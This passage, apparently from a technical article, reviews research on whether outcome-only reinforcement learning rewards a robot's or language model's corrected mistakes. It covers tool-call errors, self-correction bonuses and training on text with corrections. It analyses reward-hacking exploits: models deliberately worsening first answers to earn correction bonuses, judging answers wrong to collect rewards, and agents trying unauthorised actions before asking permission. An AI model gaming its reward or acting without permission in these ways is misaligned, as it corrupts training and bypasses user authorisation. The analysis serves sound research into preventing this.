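The mistake still gets credit for the human's success, but the robot earns more by avoiding it. A robot that can't yet finish alone doesn't have that option. A mistake that brings help is worth 0.20 to it, and failing without help is worth nothing, so the credit may slow its learning even if it doesn't stop it.

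Several robotics teams now treat this as a practical problem. Fang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Advantage Weighting for Online RL Fine-Tuning of VLAs*, write that giving every step of a successful attempt credit reinforces the mistakes that led to the takeover. If the attempt fails, the same rule penalises the human's corrections. Their method therefore gives credit or blame for the outcome only to the robot's steps after the last takeover, and has the robot imitate the human's steps. On three tasks with soft bags and pouches, success rose from 36% to 92%, 44% to 88% and 12% to 38% after several rounds of training. Fang and colleagues also changed other parts of the training and didn't test the credit rule by itself, so these gains are weak evidence for it.

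Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Preference-Calibrated Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, tested a correction of this kind more directly. Their method, PACT, first learns from 20 demonstrations to estimate how far a task has progressed. It then looks for stretches before a takeover in which progress went backwards. If the system rates the robot's action at the takeover above the human's, PACT lowers the target values of the steps in that stretch by the difference, with the largest reductions near its end:

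$$\text{new target} = \text{old target} - \omega \max\left(Q(s, a_{\text{robot}}) - Q(s, a_{\text{human}}),\, 0\right)$$

Here $\omega$ is a weight of at most 1. PACT also trains the robot to move towards the human's actions and away from its own rejected ones. Across five tasks on a real robot arm, average success rose from 58.0% with HIL-SERL to 82.5% with PACT, and the share of steps that humans controlled fell from 47.1% to 32.3%. Removing only the value correction, which was tested on one task, lowered success after 30 minutes from 90% to 60%.

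That comparison supports the idea that the extra credit does harm. A second measurement in the study is weaker evidence than it appears. HIL-SERL rated the steps before a takeover 0.02 to 0.11 higher than the return that followed, and Liu, Liu and colleagues take this as a sign of undeserved credit. But that return already included the human's rescue, so a system that gave the mistake full credit for the rescue, and estimated that return perfectly, would show no error on this measure.

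Penalties for takeovers have also become more refined since HACO. *Res-HIL* (2026) spreads the penalty over several steps before each takeover, with the largest share on the last step, to allow for a supervisor who reacts late. It also penalises only the first few takeovers in an attempt, so that the penalties don't outweigh the reward for finishing. The drawback is that any later takeovers in that attempt carry no penalty.

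## Are mistakes rewarded when they are put right before the end?

When a robot completes a task with human help, training can reward the mistake that made the help necessary. Language models that use software tools face a similar problem without a human, because a program's error message often shows how to fix a faulty request. Many developers train these models with an **outcome-only reward**, which depends only on the final result.

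Suppose a model has to add up the first 100 prime numbers by writing Python code:

1. The model writes code that misspells the name of a function.
2. The interpreter, the program that runs the code, returns an error message.
3. The model corrects the spelling, and the code runs.
4. The model gives the right answer.

This attempt earns a reward of 1. If half the attempts in its group fail and earn 0, the mean and the standard deviation are both 0.5, so its advantage under GRPO is +1. GRPO applies that advantage to everything the model wrote, so it rewards the misspelling as much as the fix and the answer. Developers usually leave the error message out of the update because the model didn't write it.

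### When failed attempts cancel the credit

The same misspelling will normally turn up in failed attempts too, and those push it down. Take a group of four:

| Attempt | Misspelling | Answer | Push on the misspelling |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes, then fixed | Right | +1 |
| B | Yes, never fixed | Wrong | −1 |
| C | No | Right | None |
| D | No | Wrong | None |

The pushes cancel out. If attempt D had contained the misspelling as well, the total would be −1.

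The average push on a mistake is $-rq(1-q)$, as it is for the pointless moves of agents trained with GRPO. Here $q$ is the share of attempts that contain the mistake, and $r$ is how much the mistake lowers the chance of success. Being able to correct a mistake reduces $r$, which weakens the pressure against the mistake but doesn't by itself cause training to reward it. If $q = 0.2$ and the success rate is 30% with the mistake and 70% without it, the push is −0.064. If the model gets better at fixing the mistake and the success rate with it rises to 68%, the push is −0.0032, which is twenty times weaker.

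Models get better at correcting their mistakes during training. *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (2026) describes a test in which a model, before and after reinforcement learning, continued from the same 191 partial attempts, each containing a failed tool call. The trained version fixed the call in its next action 41.4% of the time, compared with 27.2% for the original.

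Training can also reinforce a mistake that tends to accompany a good strategy. Suppose half of a model's attempts use no code and succeed 30% of the time, a quarter use code that runs first time and succeed 70% of the time, and a quarter contain a faulty call and succeed 60% of the time. The average success rate is 47.5%, so training reinforces the faulty calls along with the clean ones. Once the model always uses code, the average is 65% and training discourages the faulty calls.

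### Errors that level off

In *rStar2-Agent*, Shang, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained two models to solve competition mathematics problems using Python, with plain GRPO and an outcome-only reward. They measured the share of tool calls that were faulty in attempts that ended with the right answer. This share fell at first, then levelled off at about 15% for Qwen2.5-32B and 10% for Qwen3-14B. They conclude that the reward taught the models to treat these errors as acceptable.

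That reading is plausible, but the errors were still rarer than at the start of training, even though training did not eliminate them. The models may also have reached the limit of their ability to write working code.

The researchers' remedy, Resample on Correct, keeps the outcome-only reward but changes which attempts the model learns from. The model makes 32 attempts at each problem, and the algorithm keeps 16. It picks half of the failures at random and half of the successes, favoring successes with few faulty tool calls and tidy formatting. It treats a success with no tool calls as if half its calls had failed, so that the model doesn't learn to avoid the tool.

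Suppose 16 of the 32 attempts succeed, and a mistake appears in 8 of the successes and 8 of the failures. Under plain GRPO, the pushes on the mistake add up to 8 − 8 = 0. If the algorithm keeps 2 of the successes with the mistake and 4 of the failures with it, the pushes add up to 2 − 4 = −2, so the mistake becomes less likely even though the reward doesn't penalise it. The method can't help when all 32 attempts succeed, because every advantage is then zero. This is common late in training. By the end of the second of three stages, the model was solving over 70% of the problems in a batch on every attempt.

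With this method, the share of faulty calls kept falling in both models instead of levelling off, which counts against the idea that the models had reached the limit of their ability. If the researchers counted errors after picking cleaner attempts, the selection would lower the measured share immediately, but it wouldn't explain the continued fall.

In a 300-step comparison on two years of the AIME, an American school mathematics competition, the method also gave higher accuracy and shorter answers than plain GRPO. It's less clear how much of the improvement came from cleaner code, since the method also had twice as many attempts to choose from and selected for formatting. Selecting on intermediate behaviour can also lower scores, as it did when Shang and colleagues tried to filter out repetitive successes. They found that the filter was removing attempts in which the model ran similar code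 twice to check a result.

### Does a model learn to make errors on purpose?

Ouyang, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *RS-Claw-Evolution*, make a stronger claim. They trained small models to analyse satellite data by writing code, and they warn that a model whose errors share the credit for success may end up "deliberately outputting erroneous actions". Their remedy changes the advantage of individual steps in attempts that end with the right answer:

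$$A_{i,t} = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } A_i > 0 \text{ and step } t \text{ caused an error} \\ 0 & \text{if } A_i < 0 \text{ and step } t \text{ was part of the recovery} \\ A_i & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

In the prime-number example, the misspelling would get 0, while the fix and the answer would keep their +1. Failed attempts would still make the misspelling less likely. The second line matters because the full method deducts points from a right answer for every step and error, so a slow but correct attempt can score below the group's average.

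They tested several versions of a 4-billion-parameter model on 176 tasks that it had not trained on.

| Training | Right answers | Steps that caused an error |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 41.5% | 31.6% |
| Plain GRPO, outcome-only reward | 58.5% | 10.3% |
| Outcome-only reward, with the zeroed steps | 61.9% | 8.0% |
| Detailed reward, without the zeroed steps | 63.1% | 7.7% |
| Detailed reward, with the zeroed steps | 65.9% | 6.1% |

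Ouyang and colleagues argue from the reward arithmetic that a model could learn to make errors on purpose, but they didn't observe one doing so. Plain GRPO, which gives corrected errors full credit, cut the error rate by two-thirds.

The table gives some support to a weaker claim, that undeserved credit helps some errors persist. With an outcome-only reward, a right answer never has a negative advantage, so the second line of the formula never applies. The fall from 10.3% to 8.0% therefore comes either from zeroing errors or from chance. The effect is small. The attempts also became longer, so errors per task fell only from about 1.2 to 1.0, and the gain in accuracy was six tasks.

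### Runs in which errors became more frequent

*EmbodyAgent* (2026) reports what seems to be a real increase. Its developers trained a model to control a simulated robot by writing code, and based the reward on whether the robot completed the task. When code failed, the error message stayed in the model's context and affected what the model wrote next. Attempts that eventually passed got a positive advantage even after several rounds of errors and retries. Runtime errors came to account for nearly all the failures while the overall success rate was still climbing. The developers noticed only because they logged each type of failure separately.

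At that point, the model succeeded on about 35% of test tasks. At a 35% success rate, a successful attempt has an advantage of about +1.36 under GRPO, whether it contains no errors or ten. The developers then added safeguards, including cutting off loops of four errors and replacing extremely long attempts. Runtime errors fell from 69 to 14 per 100, and the success rate on test tasks rose to 84%.

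This is the best evidence that outcome-only training can make corrected mistakes more common, at least for a while. But the explanation comes from reading the transcripts, and the safeguards both removed the credit for errors and kept long chains of error messages out of the training data. A better test would have set the advantage of the faulty steps to zero and changed nothing else.

Errors can also rise because of penalties rather than rewards. *When Credit Turns Against Tools* (2026) describes a 3-billion-parameter model whose tool calls failed more often as training went on, although it used tools about as much as before. Its accuracy in mathematics rose at first, then fell below that of a model trained without tools. The training updates were penalising tool calls in general, including good ones. Models tend to retry after a tool call fails, and in all four models tested, these retries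 were more common in attempts that ended with a wrong answer.

Suppose a right attempt has two turns and one tool call of 100 tokens, and a wrong attempt has four turns and three such calls. The version of GRPO in this study averages the reward over turns, so the mean is 2/6 and the advantages are +1.414 and −0.707. The pushes on the tokens in tool calls add up to

$$100 \times 1.414 - 300 \times 0.707 = -70.7$$

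If the second call in the wrong attempt fixed the first one perfectly, the update still makes it less likely.

The remedy in this study raises the advantage of all tool-call tokens in a group, including those in faulty calls, by the same amount, just enough to stop their average from being negative. Even so, when a 1.5-billion-parameter model was trained with the full method, 86.3% of its calls ran, compared with 79.5% for an older way of training tool use. The full method has two other parts, so the bonus may not have caused the improvement, but it evidently didn't lead the model to make mostly faulty calls.

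Whether training rewards or penalises a corrected mistake depends on how often attempts that contain it succeed. If retries usually rescue a robot's task, training can make the original errors more likely. It can also make good calls less likely on a mathematics problem, if retries occur mostly in attempts that were likely to fail anyway. Gradient coupling, in which an update for one situation also affects similar ones, may preserve some mistakes however often those attempts succeed.

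### Penalising each failed call

Developers can penalize the faulty step directly. *CodeDance* (2025) trains a model to answer questions about images by writing code. Each failed execution receives a penalty of −0.5, even when the final answer is right. The method calculates a separate advantage for each step from that step's penalty and any later ones, so a failed call scores worse than the clean retry that follows it.

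A penalty on the whole attempt is much less precise. Ouyang and colleagues' detailed reward gives 10 points for a right answer and subtracts 0.1 for each step and 0.25 for each error. Suppose a group of twelve attempts contains three clean successes with ten steps, three successes with one error and one extra step, and six failures that score −0.5. The clean successes get an advantage of +1.04 and the others +0.96, so the error still gets nearly full credit. If all twelve attempts succeed and half contain the error, the clean ones get +1 and the rest get −1. The penalty works well in this case, whereas the model would learn nothing from an outcome-only reward because all twelve attempts would score the same.

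Shang and colleagues rejected penalties for errors, arguing that they can discourage a model from exploring early in training and invite reward hacking. Li, Zou and Liu (2025) had found in *ToRL* that deducting 0.5 for code that didn't run failed to improve a mathematics model. They suspected that the model was writing overly simple code to avoid the penalty, but didn't test this.

Their suspicion is reasonable. They scored right answers 1 and wrong answers −1. If a piece of code has a 30% chance of failing, the penalty lowers the average score by 0.15, so writing the code improves the score only if it raises the chance of a right answer by more than 7.5 percentage points. The share of code that ran successfully went up even without the penalty, but this is weak evidence about corrected mistakes because the model could normally run code only once per answer.

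Smaller penalties may avoid the problem. In *Teaching Language Models to Reason with Tools* (2025), a penalty of 0.1 for faulty code raised a model's peak accuracy on the 2024 AIME from 37.9% to 43.1%. A penalty of 0.5 made training less stable, but the researchers tested it on a different starting model, so the larger penalty may not be the only cause of the instability.

A gentler option is to lower the reward as the number of steps rises. *Agentic Jigsaw Interaction Learning for Enhancing Visual Perception and Reasoning* (2025) does this and has no separate penalty for invalid code, so a corrected error lowers the reward only through the extra steps needed to fix it. Another approach is to grade individual actions against written criteria. *Nanbeige4.2-3B* (2026) reports that combining these grades with an outcome reward reduced the rate of faulty actions by about 20%, while the model's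 score on a set of tasks rose from 66.0 to a peak of 71.0. Some of the reduction in faulty actions probably came from the outcome reward, since plain GRPO reduced errors in the satellite study.

### Taking the mistake out of the training data

Developers can also edit a corrected mistake out before the update instead of penalising it. *CLEANER* (2026) does this during reinforcement learning. When a call fails, the model sees the error message and writes a correction, and the method then replaces the failed call with the correction. In the prime-number example, the model would train on an attempt in which the function was spelled correctly the first time. This avoids rewarding the misspelling, but the model doesn't learn from that attempt how to respond to error messages, which it will still need to do when it makes a mistake in use.

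In *Guided by Trajectories*, Gong, Yue and colleagues (2026) had a language model rewrite poor attempts, including some that had reached the right answer. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on the rewrites and on attempts that were already good. They also trained a reward model to prefer the rewrites to the originals, and used its scores in reinforcement learning when the answer was at least partly right. The final model averaged 34.4% on nine tests, compared with 30.3% for ordinary fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning.

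It's hard to tell which part of the method helped. The version without the extra reward has the same scores as the ordinary baseline, even though the baseline is supposed to lack the rewrites too. An attempt also loses points for words such as "maybe" and "recheck", so the method could discourage a model from openly doubting its work as well as from making mistakes.

### Training only on the recovery

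Fission-GRPO, the method that Zhang and colleagues developed for failed tool calls, trains the model to recover from a mistake without rewarding the mistake itself. After an ordinary GRPO update, it takes each failed attempt, adds an error message and has the model make a fresh group of attempts from that point. It calculates advantages by comparing these new attempts only with one another. Because the failed call is now part of the prompt, like the user's question, a successful recovery can't make that call more likely.

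On a test of tool use over several turns, this raised the accuracy of an 8-billion-parameter model from 42.75% with GRPO to 46.75%. The model's chance of succeeding after an error rose by 5.7 percentage points, and its chance of succeeding without any error rose by 1.75 points on average, so practice at recovering did not make it more error-prone.

The extra training doesn't explain the gain. When Zhang and colleagues gave plain GRPO the same number of updates, it scored 41.75%. The specific error messages explain part of it, since accuracy was 44.00% when every error got the same generic message. A second model wrote many of the specific messages after seeing the correct call, so they could have given away the answer, but two people who checked 100 of them judged that 96 did not.

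### Refused actions

A blocked action followed by a successful retry has the same structure as a failed call followed by a fix. Suppose an agent tries to delete a folder without permission and the system blocks it. The agent then asks the user for permission, gets it, and completes the task. If the reward depends only on the outcome, the unauthorised attempt gets as much credit as the request for permission.

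The evidence on refusals is much thinner than the evidence on faulty code. Ouyang and colleagues counted some broken rules as errors, such as using tools without first looking them up in the required order. The model's error rate fell during training, but it combines these violations with ordinary crashes, so it doesn't show whether both became rarer. In the *ToRL* experiments, the system ignored any request to run code beyond a fixed limit. The share of the model's code that ran increased, which suggests that the model made fewer requests beyond the limit. But an ignored request is only loosely comparable to a denied one, because the model could not get permission and try again.

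Refusals may also be harder to train away than crashes, because an unauthorised action sometimes succeeds, whereas crashing code never helps. Suppose asking for permission takes one extra step, while trying without permission takes none if the system allows the attempt and two if the system blocks it (the blocked attempt, then the request). If the system blocks a share $d$ of such attempts, trying first takes $2d$ extra steps on average, which is fewer than asking first whenever $d$ is below 50%. A penalty for each step, which discourages faulty code, would then encourage the agent to act without permission. To prevent this, the developer would have to penalise every unauthorised attempt, including those the system fails to block, and exempt requests for permission from any penalty.

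## Does paying a model to revise its answer teach it to get the first one wrong?

Under an outcome-only reward, a model receives the same reward for correcting a mistake as for getting the answer right the first time. Some developers add a bonus reward for the correction because they want a model that can find and fix its own errors.

Researchers often train models to revise their answers by giving them two attempts at each question. After the first attempt, a prompt tells the model that there might be an error, and it answers again. The prompt is the same whether or not the first answer was right, so the model has to judge that itself. Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, found that Gemini 1.5 Flash was bad at this before training. On 500 mathematics problems, its accuracy fell from 52.6% on the first attempt to 41.4%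 on the second. It corrected a wrong answer on 4.6% of the problems and changed a right answer to a wrong one on 15.8%.

### When getting it wrong first earns more

Let $r_1$ and $r_2$ be the scores for the two answers, each 1 if right and 0 if wrong. To encourage correction, a developer can add a bonus for improvement, so that the second answer earns $r_2 + \alpha(r_2 - r_1)$. The bonus is positive when the model fixes a mistake and negative when it spoils a right answer. If training also credits the first answer with what the second one earns, discounted by $\gamma$, the return from the first answer onward is

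$$G = r_1 + \gamma\left[r_2 + \alpha(r_2 - r_1)\right]$$

| First answer, second answer | Return | With α = 1, γ = 0.8 | With α = 10, γ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, right | $1 + \gamma$ | 1.8 | 2 |
| Wrong, right | $\gamma(1 + \alpha)$ | 1.6 | 11 |
| Right, wrong | $1 - \alpha\gamma$ | 0.2 | −9 |
| Wrong, wrong | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Getting the first answer wrong and then fixing it beats being right twice when $\gamma(1+\alpha) > 1 + \gamma$, which simplifies to

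$$\alpha\gamma > 1$$

This assumes that the second answer is always right. If the model fixes a wrong answer with probability $p$ and keeps a right one with probability $k$, the expected returns are

$$G_{\text{wrong first}} = \gamma(1+\alpha)\,p, \qquad G_{\text{right first}} = 1 - \alpha\gamma + \gamma(1+\alpha)\,k$$

Models trained this way tend to keep right answers much more reliably than they fix wrong ones, so ordinary mistakes increase the model's reward only if the bonus is well above the threshold. But a mistake on a problem the model can already solve should be easy to fix, so the simple condition is about right for those mistakes.

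The bonus resembles the potential-based rewards that penalize a learner for losing progress, but it omits the $\alpha r_1$ that a complete version would give for the first answer. With that term included and no discounting, the two bonuses would sum to $\alpha r_2$ whatever the first answer was, so the model would gain nothing by starting badly.

### A large bonus that doesn't reach the first answer

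In SCoRe (Self-Correction via Reinforcement Learning), Kumar and colleagues gave a bonus of $\alpha = 10$ for correcting a wrong first answer. With a discount factor of $\gamma = 1$, correcting a mistake would have earned a total reward of 11, and two right answers only 2. But they set $\gamma = 0$, so the update for each answer used only that answer's own reward. The first answer earned 1 if it was right and 0 if it was wrong, regardless of the second.

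Under this rule, the bonus's only effect on the average update is to give the second answer's score 11 times its normal weight. The first answer's score, $r_1$, is already fixed when the model writes its second answer, so the term $-\alpha r_1$ acts as a baseline and drops out of the average, leaving $(1+\alpha)r_2$.

When Kumar and colleagues trained Gemini on the second answer's score alone, the model stopped changing its answer rather than getting the first one wrong on purpose. Both answers improved, but without revisions the gap between them didn't grow. Writing the best answer immediately and repeating it can score as well on the training problems as improving on a first attempt, so the reward doesn't favor learning to revise.

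SCoRe tries to prevent this by training in two stages. In the first stage, only the second answer earns a reward, and a penalty keeps the first answers close to those of the original model. In the second stage, both answers earn rewards and the bonus applies.

| Training | First answer right | Second answer right |
|---|---|---|
| None | 52.6% | 41.4% |
| Single answers only | 61.8% | 59.4% |
| SCoRe without the first stage | 59.2% | 61.4% |
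| SCoRe without the bonus | 60.0% | 62.6% |
| Full SCoRe | 60.0% | 64.4% |

The bonus did not change first-answer accuracy, as expected from the arithmetic. It raised second-answer accuracy by 1.8 points, or nine problems out of 500. On a separate set of programming problems, first-answer accuracy fell from 53.7% to 52.4% after SCoRe training, a difference of only about two problems.

Kumar and colleagues also tried $\gamma = 0.8$ with $\alpha = 1$, which is below the threshold, and the model again stopped revising. They don't report a run above the threshold, but the rates measured for full SCoRe give some idea of what might have happened. It fixed 14.5% of its wrong first answers and kept about 97.7% of its right ones. At those rates, with $\alpha = 10$ and $\gamma = 1$, the average return would have been about 1.60 for a wrong first answer and 1.74 for a right one. A wrong first answer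 would have had the higher return only if the model could fix that kind of mistake more than about 16% of the time.

Other groups have also found that models become less likely to change their answers after training. In *PAG*, Jiang, Xiong and colleagues (2025) trained small models directly on two attempts, and the share of second answers that differed from the first fell sharply. Training on single answers can have the same effect. *A Simple "Try Again" Can Elicit Multi-Turn LLM Reasoning* (2025) reports that when a model trained this way failed a question five times in a row, it gave the identical wrong answer each time in nearly 70% of cases.

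### Reports of first answers getting worse

Three groups report observing the exploit. Two base this on training curves, and the third mentions it in one sentence. None says how far first-answer accuracy fell.

Cho, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Correcting Code Generation Using Small Language Models*, warn that a reward for the difference $r_2 - r_1$ alone may lead a model to degrade its first answer. They trained models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters to write Python programs, using a method called CoCoS. Its reward adds back part of the first answer's score and applies the total to both answers:

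$$R = (r_2 - r_1) + w\,r_1$$

They call the weight $\gamma$, but it doesn't discount later rewards, so $w$ is less confusing here. They tried several values, including these three:

| First answer, second answer | $w = 0$ | $w = 0.5$ | $w = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, right | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Wrong, right | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Right, wrong | −1 | −0.5 | 0 |
| Wrong, wrong | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With $w = 0$, two right answers earn no more than two wrong ones. Cho and colleagues write that this run increased the difference between the two scores "often by deliberately decreasing" the first. A training curve can show that the first score fell, but not that the model lowered it deliberately. With $w = 1$, only the second answer counts, and the model failed to learn to correct itself. Cho and colleagues settled on $w = 0.5$.

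Their remedy still rewards a fixed mistake twice as much as two right answers, but it seems to have worked. The 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model got 45.0% of its first answers right and 54.2% of its second ones. A version they trained only on second answers got 46.4% and 48.6%.

The likely reason is that small models are poor at fixing mistakes. CoCoS fixed about 20% of its wrong first answers and kept 96% of its right ones. With $w = 0.5$, a right first answer therefore earned about $0.96 - 0.5 = 0.46$ on average, and a wrong one earned 0.20. With $w = 0$ and the same rates, a right first answer would earn −0.04, less than a wrong one. These figures are approximate because CoCoS scores answers by the share of tests they pass. By this reasoning, the remedy would stop working for a model that could fix about half its mistakes.

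Jiang and colleagues found the exploit in a different form. In their method, the model answers, judges whether its answer is right, and revises it only if it judged it wrong. Each step normally earns its own reward, which does not count towards earlier steps. In one experiment, they replaced the first answer's reward with the reward for the judgement. The model came to judge almost every answer to be wrong, while its final accuracy kept rising as usual.

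Jiang and colleagues explain that the model had an incentive to give arbitrary first answers, because it could then earn the reward for calling them wrong. If it judges its serious answers correctly 80% of the time, a serious first answer earns 0.8 on average, while an obviously nonsensical one earns 1. This incentive arises when the reward for spotting mistakes is also applied to the step where the model makes them, even without a bonus for improvement.

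This is probably the best evidence that the exploit can happen, because the researchers changed the reward and the behaviour changed with it. But it is a single ablation, reported as curves. The researchers also write that the model stopped recognising wrong answers, when they appear to mean right answers.

The result depends heavily on which steps earn a reward. When Jiang and colleagues rewarded only the final output, the model judged every answer correct and never revised. When they rewarded every step, the 1.5-billion-parameter model got 62.2% of first answers and 65.2% of final answers right. A model trained on single attempts got 61.6% of first answers right.

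### First answers that slip without a bonus

Even without a bonus, being able to fix an answer later weakens the pressure to get the first one right, as it does with faulty tool calls. *Progress-SQL* (2026) describes training a model to write database queries over several turns, with a reward that normally shrinks with each extra turn. When the researchers removed this decay, the total reward kept increasing, while the number of turns fell at first and then climbed back to a high level. The model also did much worse when it had only one attempt. *Multi-turn Training with Basic Human Feedback Helps Little on LLM Reasoning* (2025) also reports that models trained over several turns got worse at answering in one, though less so when the reward decayed.

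*What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* reports a related decline in a programming task, where the reward for whole attempts rose by 0.331 during training while the average quality of individual steps fell by 0.097. That average could fall even if the model's first step on each problem is as good as before, because a model that keeps working on hard problems for longer adds more poor steps to the average.

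Weaker first answers may also be acceptable if the final ones are better. In *Teaching Models to Improve on Tape*, Bezalel, Orgad and Globerson (2025) trained Llama models on tasks such as writing a sentence with an exact number of words. A program told the model what was wrong after each attempt, and the reward was the best score in the session, so a bad first attempt didn't lower the reward if a later one was perfect. When trained on several tasks at once, Llama 2 did worse on its early attempts than a version trained on single answers, and Llama 3 did about as well as its single-answer version. With more attempts, both did better than the single-answer versions. Llama 2 succeeded 74.6% of the time within ten attempts, compared with 70.7% for its single-answer version.

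If the first answer matters in its own right, the developer can reward it separately. *MusaCoder* (2026), which trains models to write code for graphics processors, sets the reward to a weighted average of the first score and the best score in the session, plus a bonus for succeeding within two turns. With a weight of 0.5 on the first score, a wrong first answer loses the model half a point that later corrections can't recover.

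### Holding a right answer and giving up a wrong one

Models also have to decide whether to revise their answers when someone challenges them, possibly mistakenly. Abbasloo and Cheng (2026) tested this with 327 questions in *Benchmarks Don't Talk Back*. After a model answered, they showed it an opposing argument from one of 17 challengers, including the model itself, and asked it to judge the argument and answer again.

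Qwen3-8B ended on the right answer only 53.3% of the time when its first answer was right and the challenger's was wrong, but 84.1% of the time when the challenger was right and the model was wrong. Gemma-2 9B deferred to the challenger even more, with rates of 25.1% and 93.2%. Ordinary training for accuracy improved Qwen's first answers but didn't help it keep the right ones, which it did only 50.0% of the time.

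Abbasloo and Cheng's remedy, Self-Disagreement, has the model argue against its own answer in a separate context, then judge the argument and give a final answer. The model gets 1 point for a right first answer and 0.4 for correctly judging the opposing answer. It gets 1 point for a right final answer, or 2 if both earlier answers were wrong. It loses 0.5 points each time it gives up a right answer or rejects a correct challenge. Training uses the total as the reward for both the first answer and the final one, so this design could in principle reward errors.

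With correct rulings throughout, the returns for ending on the right answer are:

| First answer | Opposing answer | Return |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Right or wrong | 1 + 1 + 0.4 = 2.4 |
| Wrong | Right | 0 + 1 + 0.4 = 1.4 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 0 + 2 + 0.4 = 2.4 |

Getting the first answer wrong can at best give the model the same reward as getting it right. Even that is hard, because the model has to find an answer that neither side has given. The trained Qwen model did this in only 4.3% of such cases on the 327 questions.

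Abbasloo and Cheng nevertheless treat the exploit as a real risk and write that it "has been observed in this codebase". They don't say which rewards produced it or how bad it was. Given the arithmetic, the exploit seems more likely to have come from an earlier set of rewards than from this one.

To check whether their final models had learned to get the first answer wrong, the researchers compared first-answer accuracy before and after training. Averaged over nine benchmarks, it rose from 53.3% to 55.6% for Qwen and from 27.0% to 36.9% for Gemma. This makes a large sacrifice of first-answer accuracy unlikely, but it doesn't show that Self-Disagreement improves first answers, because, as the researchers point out, accuracy rose under every kind of training they tried.

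They also reran SCoRe, with $\alpha = 10$ and "no discounting across turns". If that means the bonus counted towards the first answer, $\alpha\gamma$ was 10, and a model could have received more reward by getting its first answer wrong and then correcting it. Qwen's first-answer accuracy still rose to 55.3%. Gemma's reached only 32.9%, the lowest of the five trained versions. The exploit could explain Gemma's low score, but so could SCoRe's first stage, which took up half of the training and holds first answers close to the original model's. The description is too brief to tell which explanation is right.

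Self-Disagreement had a much larger effect on how the models responded to challenges:

| Share ending on the right answer | Qwen before | Qwen after | Gemma before | Gemma after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model right, challenger wrong | 53.3% | 88.9% | 25.1% | 89.5% |
| Model wrong, challenger right | 84.1% | 53.3% | 93.2% | 55.4% |

The models became much better at keeping right answers and much worse at accepting valid corrections. Part of this change is better judgement, and the rest is a general shift towards keeping their answers. A model that ignored the argument would have the same odds of keeping a right answer as a wrong one. Qwen's odds of keeping a right answer were 6.0 times its odds of keeping a wrong one before training, and 9.1 times afterwards.

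Whether that shift is worthwhile depends on how often the challenger is right. Training raised Qwen's overall accuracy after a challenge from 63.5% to 75.8%, but Qwen was right in about three-quarters of the disputes where only one side was. If both versions of the model kept responding to right and wrong challenges as they did here, the trained one would do worse than the original once the challenger was right in more than about 54% of such disputes. Something similar happened to Gemma against the strongest challenger in the test, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, where training lowered its accuracy after a challenge from 76.3% to 72.3%.

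## What does a model learn from text that contains a mistake and its correction?

A bonus for revision can only teach mistakes through the reward, but a model can also learn a mistake by imitating text that contains one. Developers train language models to predict the next token, both in the long first stage on general text (pretraining) and when they later fine-tune a model on chosen examples. This training reduces a number called the **loss**:

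$$L = -\sum_t m_t \log \pi(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$$

Here $x_t$ is a token of the training text, and $m_t$ is 0 if the developer masks (excludes) that token and 1 otherwise. Training makes each unmasked token more likely after the text before it. The model still reads the masked tokens but doesn't learn to write them.

Suppose a user asks for 17 × 6, the model answers 112, the user objects, and the model corrects itself. If a developer trains on everything the model wrote, the words in bold count:

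> What is 17 × 6? **It's 112.** No, that's wrong. **Sorry, it's 102.**

The reprimand doesn't stop the model from learning the mistake, because the reprimand comes after the mistake in the text. Training makes the wrong answer, "112", more likely after the question alone, and the right answer, "102", more likely after the question, the wrong answer and the reprimand together. Someone who asks the same question in a new conversation supplies only the question, so the training has made the model more likely to answer "112".

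| Words that count | More likely after the question | More likely after the reprimand |
|---|---|---|
| Both of the model's replies | 112 | 102 |
| Only the corrected reply | No direct change | 102 |
| A rewritten text, with 102 as the only reply | 102 | No direct change |

The harm depends on how common the mistake is, because a model that fits its training text well gives each answer a probability close to its share of that text. If 20 texts in 100 mistakenly answer 112 and the rest answer 102, the model will give 112 a probability of about 0.2. A model that samples from its probabilities will make the mistake about a fifth of the time, while one that always picks the most likely answer will never make it. But if 60 texts contain the mistake, it becomes the most likely answer. This could easily happen if a developer collects conversations because they contain corrections, since nearly all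 of them will start with a mistake.

### Training on mistakes on purpose

Ye, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, tested whether training on corrected mistakes makes a model err more. They pretrained models on school mathematics problems written by a program. The most common mistake on these problems is to start working out a quantity before knowing the numbers it depends on. The researchers inserted such mistakes before solution steps and immediately followed each one with a marker that retracted it. Every model trained on the same amount of text, so those that saw more mistakes saw fewer problems.

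| Chance of a mistake before each step | Accuracy, mistakes count | Accuracy, mistakes masked |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 91.8% | – |
| 10% | 94.9% | 94.8% |
| 20% | 96.2% | 96.3% |
| 50% | 97.5% | 97.7% |

Accuracy rose with the number of mistakes in the training text, and masking made almost no difference to accuracy. The models also made few mistakes themselves. At the 20% rate, a 16-step solution in the training text would contain about four mistakes, but the model retracted fewer than 0.3 steps per problem, even on long problems. At the 50% rate, it retracted two to four steps per problem, and masking reduced that number.

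Ye and colleagues explain that a correct step was still more likely than a mistake at the 20% rate. Even at 50%, each correct step can be more likely than any particular mistake if the mistakes vary. For example, if two correct steps and eight wrong ones are possible, each correct one has a probability of 0.25 and each wrong one about 0.06.

Masking mattered more in fine-tuning. Ye and colleagues took a model pretrained on clean solutions and fine-tuned it on text with the 20% mistake rate, using LoRA, which freezes the model and trains a small set of added weights. With few added weights, accuracy fell from 91.8% to 85.2% without masking and to 90.5% with it. With many more added weights, accuracy was 91.8% without masking and 92.7% with it. Training all the model's weights gave 96.9% either way, though that model had seen twice as much text. When few weights are added, the model seems to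 learn to make mistakes more easily than it learns to correct them.

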